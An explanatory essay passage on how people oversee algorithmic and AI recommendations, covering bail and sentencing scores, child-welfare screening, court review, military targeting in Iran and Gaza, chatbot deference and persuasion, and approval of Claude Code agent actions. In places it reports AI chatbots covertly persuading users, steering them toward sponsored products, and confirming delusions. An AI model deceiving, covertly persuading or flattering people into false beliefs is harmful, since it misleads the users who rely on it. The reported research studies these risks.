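The Wisconsin trial, which seems to favour human judgement, and this study, which seems to favour the algorithm, tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioner's decisions with the recommendations as they stood, including a threshold that led the tool to recommend cash bail more often than the commissioner wanted. Angelova and colleagues removed any such difference by equalising the release rates. The mid-Atlantic scores also predicted misconduct well, unlike the Wisconsin scores. An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still give bad recommendations if officials set the threshold in the wrong place.

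### Sentencing, elections and race

Judges may consider more than risk at sentencing, so a judge who departs from the score has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, evaluated the adoption of risk scores for sentencing. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores got longer sentences, those with low scores got shorter ones, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

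The state had wanted the scores to reduce the prison population. The 2024 version found no detectable reduction in imprisonment or gain in public safety. Measuring whether adoption changed these totals doesn't require working out what each prisoner would have done if free, but it cannot show which individual departures from the scores were mistakes.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests they had aims besides preventing reoffending. A judge might, for instance, give a 19-year-old a lighter sentence because young people are less culpable, even though they are also more likely to reoffend. A more accurate risk score would not change this reasoning, because the score does not measure culpability. The judge is exercising effective control, even if researchers studying reoffending would count the decision as a failure to use good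 advice.

Judges also follow or depart from advice for reasons that are harder to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Agreement with the algorithm rose because of the election, not because the advice or the judges' use of it had improved.

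Discretion can also introduce racial bias, even when every judge sees the same kind of score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research on Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. A binding rule would have removed both differences but kept any bias in the score itself.

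Judges' discretion, whether used well or badly, seems to have limited the influence of these tools. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

The best evidence for keeping human discretion comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk-scoring tool. For each report, it scores every child from 1 to 20 on how likely they are to be removed from home and how likely they are to be the subject of another report, then shows the screener the highest score. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener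 needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

For some time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the information that the model used, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. Most of these errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, since screeners had no choice about those.

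The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners also did not simply follow the score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that qualified for the mandatory label about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when the label appeared correctly.

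Screeners were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They closed the other 43% of the mislabelled cases, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. By comparison, they investigated fewer than 45% of all cases that did not qualify for the label. The false label may have caused some unnecessary investigations, although many of the mislabelled cases were probably close to the threshold and more worrying than average. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable tendency to discount scores that were too high when the displayed score was below the top band.

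The screeners had information that the score did not reflect. They heard what the caller said, and they could open the county's records, which showed the family's correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about the second generation of operators in automated plants.

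The screeners did not necessarily notice the fault. A screener who ignored the score and judged each family from the call and the records would also make decisions that fitted the correct score better than the displayed one. The screeners may have been as unaware of a fault as most participants in the heart-sound experiment, but they had better information apart from the tool, and the tool's errors were much milder.

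The study's standard of correctness is also limited, because it treats a score as wrong if it differs from what the working model would have produced, whether or not it misjudges the danger to the child. The investigators' findings are a better test. Among the reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15 that screeners sent for investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that screeners were right to send more of the underestimated cases for investigation. But the selection problem applies here too, because nobody visited the families whose cases the screeners closed.

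If the county had made the label binding, it would have investigated every mislabelled family. The screeners protected families from a faulty algorithm, although the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, on average, made a working algorithm's decisions worse. Human discretion could therefore be worth keeping to guard against faults, even if it lowers accuracy in an ordinary year. Its value depends on how often the algorithm fails and on whether the staff have their own access to the facts. A judge who sees only a summary of the information used to calculate the score would have little chance of noticing that some of that information was wrong.

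### Court reviewers who could check the AI's evidence

Some court work involves checking documents rather than predicting behaviour, so an expert can establish the right answer afterwards. One example is the default judgment, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant has not responded. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When they don't, court staff must themselves check that the company suing has met the legal requirements. Staff have about four minutes per file, and the files average 55 pages.

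Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. (Some cases may have had more than one kind.)

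The researchers then built an assistant that checks seven requirements. For each one, the language model GPT-4.1 picks out relevant quotations and tables from the file. The software discards any it cannot find in the original documents. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with links to the pages it quoted.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed up to 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. Half of the students, chosen at random, had the assistant. The researchers compared each group's 204 case reviews with the majority verdict of three trained annotators.

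| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
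| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0%, and cut the time spent on each requirement by 25.9%. Students using it also did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance.

The students caught most of the AI's errors, but they showed some over-reliance, accepting wrong recommendations in some cases that students without the AI had judged correctly. The table also implies under-reliance. The AI was wrong about 7% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements. Correcting more than half of those errors should have put the students at least 3.5 percentage points ahead of it, but they finished only about one point ahead. They must have lost the rest by rejecting correct recommendations.

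The results are still better than in most laboratory experiments with explanations, probably because students could check these explanations against the file. Searching 55 pages for the date of a last payment takes much longer than opening the page where the AI found it, and the largest time savings were mostly on requirements of this kind. A bail judge can't check a risk score this way, because the file doesn't show whether the defendant will return to court.

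Los Angeles court staff have more experience than the students, but they have less than half as much time and no fixed checklist. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, and the court rejected none of the six for those defects. An assistant might therefore help the staff more than it helped the students. But staff in a hurry might accept its recommendations without opening the quotations, and their reliance on it could change over months of use. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court to find out.

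## Military commanders with AI target recommendations

Court reviewers in Los Angeles could check the AI's evidence by opening the page it quoted, but an officer who approves an air strike usually cannot visit the target. The officer relies on satellite pictures and database entries that other people compiled, sometimes years earlier. Armies increasingly use AI to sort this material. In February 2024, an official at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes. The operation in Iraq and Syria had more than 85 targets, whereas American forces struck more than 1,000 on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran.

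### From a satellite picture to a strike

The software behind both operations came from a Pentagon programme called Maven. The American company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A list of staff roles in Defense One (2026) shows that military staff also work on most of these tasks.

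| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a site | Combines satellite, drone, radar and signals data, and classifies objects | Analysts decide what the site is and record it in a database |
| Proposing targets | Ranks targets by importance | Planners assemble a list, and a senior officer approves additions |
| Vetting | Warns that a record is out of date | Officials review disagreements and new images, if the commander asks |
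| Choosing a weapon | Recommends one | A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions |
| Legal review | Drafts a justification | A lawyer advises the commander |
| Striking | Assembles the details of the strike | The commander decides, staff issue orders and crews launch |

Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and its doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike, so commanders have formal authority over whatever Maven recommends. But their decision depends on an earlier designation of the building as a target, which may have happened long before. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance, and that these targets may go unreviewed until the military considers a strike.

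Vetting could catch a change in the meantime. It is optional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), although one former intelligence official called skipping it for the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable". Centcom reportedly did vet targets before the war, so the quality of the vetting matters more than whether it took place.

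### One target every 86 seconds

A rate of 1,000 targets a day averages one about every 86 seconds, but people can spend much longer than that on each target. General Caine said in Al-Monitor (2026) that the first day followed months and sometimes years of planning. The United States and Israel had spent thousands of hours on a joint target list, according to an Israeli official cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *US targets numerous Iranian military assets in first day of operation*. If they had spent 3,000 hours on 1,000 targets, for example, that would average three hours per target.

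People also work in parallel. Twenty teams reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one at a time, could spend almost 29 minutes on each. A commander who had to approve every target personally, and did nothing else for three ten-hour days, would have 108 seconds for each and would depend on what the teams had already checked. Armies can also divide approvals among officers, and Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. Nobody has published how many officers approved the Iranian targets or how long they took.

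Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times. Commanders could have used the time saved to check the targets more carefully or to strike more of them. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them.

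Suppose it takes 30 minutes to check a site against recent satellite images, maps and the internet. Checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, which is 50 hours each for ten people, or more than 12 forty-hour weeks for one person. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Centcom had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war, though it later refilled a handful of positions. An organisation that plans for months has time for 500 hours of checking, so a large number of targets does not by itself make careful review impossible, but it does make review easy to leave out. Errors accumulate if nobody checks. If one record in 500 were wrong, 1,000 strikes would include two mistakes, and the 13,000 targets that O'Connor reports for the first month would include 26.

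### What is known about the school in Minab

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound in 2013 and a fence between them by 2016, and the school had its own website.

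American responsibility for the attack is well supported, although the United States has not publicly accepted it. The government has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars (2026), and President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to tell what happened. But officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. United Nations investigators also attributed the strike to the United States, and found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime.

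The reasons for the mistake are less certain. An Air Force general from outside Centcom investigated and submitted the findings in April, but Centcom did not release them. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, an official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, a group of senators demanded the complete report in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Until it does, most of what is known about its internal decisions comes from anonymous officials.

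These officials agree that the targeting record was out of date. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but noted them in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry, which still described a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's software displayed alerts when a record needed checking again. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency". Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and threatening targets first.

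The third charge is over-reliance on AI. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if the software worked as designed, staff could have relied on it too much by expecting it to make checks that it didn't. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such problems, according to a person familiar with the matter.

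If all these accounts are right, people ignored a correct warning from one computer system and were reassured when another gave no warning. The latter is automation bias, but distrusting machines in general would not have led anyone to heed the warning. The warning was also weak, because it indicated only that a record was old, as many were, and not that the building had become a school.

Former officials quoted by Military Times blame "Humans — not AI", because people had supplied the outdated data. Newser, summarising the same account, adds that current AI tools are less involved with fixed military sites. The Los Angeles Times reports a larger role for AI. It says staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven's reported accuracy of roughly 60% at identifying objects probably matters little here, because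 the false description came from a database, not a misread image. People evidently made the original error. Maven may have made it harder to catch by speeding up the later steps, but the published evidence cannot show whether slower planning would have caught it. Staff also misidentified the target of a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

### Lavender and the claim of 20 seconds

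Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza for *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. They said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

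If those figures are right, a list of 100 names would include about ten people listed by mistake, and the check would catch only the women among them. A man whom Lavender had confused with a militant of the same name would pass. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 names an hour, and the agreement rate would be close to 100% however accurate the list was.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether a target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. This conflicts with the officers' account of what Lavender does, but the two accounts of the review could both be accurate, because the officers described what they did and the military mostly described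 what its rules require. The military has not published records of how long each file stayed open or how often analysts rejected a name, which would help to establish how targets were reviewed.

Unlike the 86-second average in Iran, the 20 seconds in Gaza is the time that officers said they personally spent on a decision.

### How knowledge of AI changes reliance

Officers might review recommendations better if they understood the systems that produce them. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect of such knowledge in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at images of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or an adversary. After answering, some saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. Horowitz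 and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

This pattern fits the reports from Centcom, where staff who used Maven every day seem to have misunderstood what it checked. A short introduction to a system may give people enough confidence to use it without teaching them where it fails. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Trained officers might be more careful, but they might also have less time to check the AI's recommendations.

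### Who decided to strike Minab

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that humans keep final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision about the school. Nothing in the published reporting suggests that Maven launched an attack by itself. This establishes formal authority, but effective control depends on what the approver saw, how long they had, and whether they could realistically have refused.

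The officer who approved the site apparently had a record of a Revolutionary Guard facility and perhaps an alert that the record was old, but not the analyst's remark from 2019. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used images that were seven years old. Even those might have been enough to make someone who looked closely doubt the record, since a commercial satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Nobody has reported whether the officer opened any picture.

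The time available is also unknown. Staff assembled lists in minutes, but planning had gone on for months, and the approval could have come at any point. Newser's summary mentions a recheck in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which would have been plenty of time for an internet search if anyone had been free to do one and had known that this site needed it.

Officers seem to have been able to refuse this one target. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a target could join a strike list only if a senior officer approved it. The target was a building, so it would not have moved while analysts checked it again. The delay would have worked somewhat against the planners' aim of paralysing Iran's forces before they could respond. Refusing every target with an old record would have been much harder, because it could have removed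 a large part of the first day's list when the administration was demanding an overwhelming assault. Officers could reject any target they had a particular reason to doubt, but they had little help in finding such a reason.

On this evidence, the people who approved the target had formal authority but probably lacked effective control. The missing information was obtainable, and Centcom could have made time to look for it. Commanders who set the pace and officials who cut the review staff therefore share responsibility with whoever approved the target. In the Israeli case, the officers' account would imply even less control, since 20 seconds is hardly enough time to find a reason to refuse. The military's account would imply considerably more control if its analysts followed the rules.

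### What Washington and Beijing said about human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

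Without a text, neither country has committed itself to a definition of "involved" or to any way of checking the other's conduct. Involvement is also a low standard, met by an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and by the analysts, planners and at least one senior officer who helped select the school in Minab.

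## Chatbot users and people who approve an agent's actions

A person who asks a chatbot for advice at home has more formal authority than a judge or a targeting officer, because they can choose whether to ask and can ignore the reply without explaining themselves to a superior. With an agent, which can run commands, send email or buy things, the person often only approves the actions it proposes.

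### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation with each answer.

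The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without the chatbot. The others opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was not, including questions where they didn't open it.

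Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the chatbot misled fewer people than the 79.8% suggests, because many people give the same wrong answers without it. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all questions. If they affected only the 53% of cases in which people opened the chatbot, they lowered accuracy in those cases by about 27 points, so roughly a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would have been right without it.

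It was also reasonable to trust the chatbot. Participants had no reason to expect it to get half of these puzzles wrong, and nobody in the first experiment told them which answers were right. Even with this sabotaged chatbot, people averaged about 51% correct, five percentage points more than people without it. Their confidence is harder to justify. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, and it did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

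In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but it hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit).

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because they received both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped.

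| Share of questions answered correctly | Control group | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot unavailable | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with payment and feedback did better in every row, including on the one question they had to answer without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored about 19 points lower than on that question, while the control group scored about 12 points lower than on that question. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, but payment and feedback did not remove the harm from the chatbot's wrong answers.

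### Handing over personal judgements

Many questions that people bring to a chatbot, such as whether to leave a partner, have no answer that a researcher could mark. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked instead for conversations in which users might be handing over their judgement. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and rated each from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

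- false beliefs, for example when the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot
- value judgements that are not the user's own, for example when a user keeps asking the AI who is right or wrong
- actions that do not fit the user's values, for example when a user sends a partner messages that the AI wrote

The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

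These figures measure potential harm. Sharma and colleagues could detect that a user had asked for the exact words of a reply to a partner, but not whether the reply expressed what the user felt. In 0.018% of conversations they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the AI had drafted ("it wasn't me"). In 0.048% they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief. They consider these minimum rates, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

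With rates this low, a few classification errors could change the results considerably. In a validation test, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risks. They may have enjoyed the flattery or wanted someone else to decide. Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their values. They accept that it can also be reasonable, as when patients defer to doctors.

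### Persuasion and deference

A person who defers accepts an answer because of who or what gave it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. A chatbot can persuade someone who never asked for advice, and a driver can defer to a navigation app while still believing another route is faster.

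Researchers could distinguish deference from persuasion by withholding the chatbot's reasons. If people follow its answers just as often without the reasons as with them, they are deferring. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave an explanation, so it may have persuaded some of the participants who seemed to surrender.

AI is now better than human experts at persuading people in text conversations. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. This was true even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the AI's lead at about five percentage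 points.

The AI's lead over the experts seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. After coaching, the experts tied with an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that people were responding to the reasons they were given. But someone who receives a dozen facts in a minute has little chance to check them and may have to take most of them on trust, which is close to deference.

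These participants had agreed to talk with someone who was trying to change their mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

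Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli likewise found no evidence of large effects outside experiments. People evidently keep some control by choosing what to talk about. The covert chatbot may also have had few chances to argue, since many people rarely discuss economic policy. The result might be different for a subject that users raise every day. A one-point shift could still matter in a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users in the same direction.

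People do seek out advice about money, and a chatbot can strongly influence their choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

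*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that warning people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them did make them less easily persuaded on British policy questions. One version of the warning showed them the chatbot's instructions. A warning about intent may be more useful than a disclosed interest, because people then know what the chatbot is about to do. But the subjects were also very different, so the contrast may have other causes.

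### Approving each step

An agent acting for someone may present only a request for permission, with no argument to weigh. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

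Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while an automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". It resembles the loss of attention that Bainbridge described in plant operators.

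Anthropic was testing its own product, and its testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have caught them all, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a false alarm rate. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half.

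Claude Code's users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent submits for approval. The agent presents each plan once, before the work starts, and the plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent. A user who rejects a bad plan and then approves nothing else may therefore have more control than one who clicks "approve" 200 times.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default. It lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones. When a command is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve commands again. The new default probably makes users safer, but it also gives Anthropic more control, because its rules now determine which commands a user sees.

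### Interrupting instead of approving

Many users had stopped approving each step long before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise. They have little need to interrupt when they approve every command, but if they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. The trivia teams similarly muted an agent after seeing it fail. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give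 it missing technical information.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. People who go on to use an agent 750 times may have trusted it more from the start. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often, and those users did let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. An interruption rate, like an override rate, does not measure whether people stepped in at the right moments.

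The agent does part of the supervision itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Users therefore don't have to watch constantly, but only if the agent detects when it needs help.

Users can interrupt an agent instead of approving each action when they can see what it is doing and can undo it. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, so the user has to decide on such actions beforehand. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, 250 actions would include about two irreversible ones. A user who has to approve only those two can read both carefully, and will have more control than one who skims all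 250.

### What the user of a shopping agent decides

In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reports that Dots come with rules about which actions need approval and that users can add their own. Since November, some users have been able to let a Dot pay with their credit card.

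Suppose someone asks a Dot for a flight from New York to Chicago on Friday for under $300. The user has specified the destination, the day and the price limit, but not the time of day, the airport, or whether the ticket should be refundable. The Dot can ask about these or decide them itself. If it doesn't ask, a user who has never thought about refunds may not realize there was a choice.

The Dot might then find 60 flights and show the user three. The agreement rate will be 100% whichever of the three the user picks, because the Dot has already ruled out the other 57. It may have left some out for reasons unrelated to the request. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Delta and United do not allow agents to make purchases, so a Dot might omit their flights even if one of them suits the user best.

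A company could also profit from deciding what appears on the list. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, people chose a sponsored book nearly three times as often. The study does not show that Dots favour sponsors, but a user who saw only three flights would find it hard to tell if one did.

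Users have the most control at the point of payment. According to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*, they can review the purchase and its total cost, and must then approve it with a fingerprint or face scan. The scan confirms who approved the purchase, but not whether they compared it with alternatives. Approval fatigue should be a smaller problem here than in programming, because most people buy only a few things a week and can see the price.

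That could change, because OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some kinds of purchase in advance. A user who had approved any flight under $300 would then have made the final decision before seeing a flight. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends telling a Dot that a budget is not permission to buy, and letting it draft emails but not send them. A draft shows the user everything the recipient will read, but it is only one option, which the user didn't write. Some of the Claude users who regretted a message had sent one that the AI drafted.

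### Reasons to delegate, and reasons not to

The simplest argument for delegation is that it saves time. Antena 3's *Un jurnalist BBC s-a lăsat pe mâna inteligenței artificiale* describes how Tristan Redman, a BBC journalist, let an agent organise family life for a month. An agent he chose earlier had kept asking for permission to see personal information. This one did little in the first week, but once Redman gave it more to do, it planned meals, prepared shopping orders and pursued compensation for a delayed flight. Redman began to feel that it was saving time, though it would have saved much less if it had needed to ask him about every ingredient.

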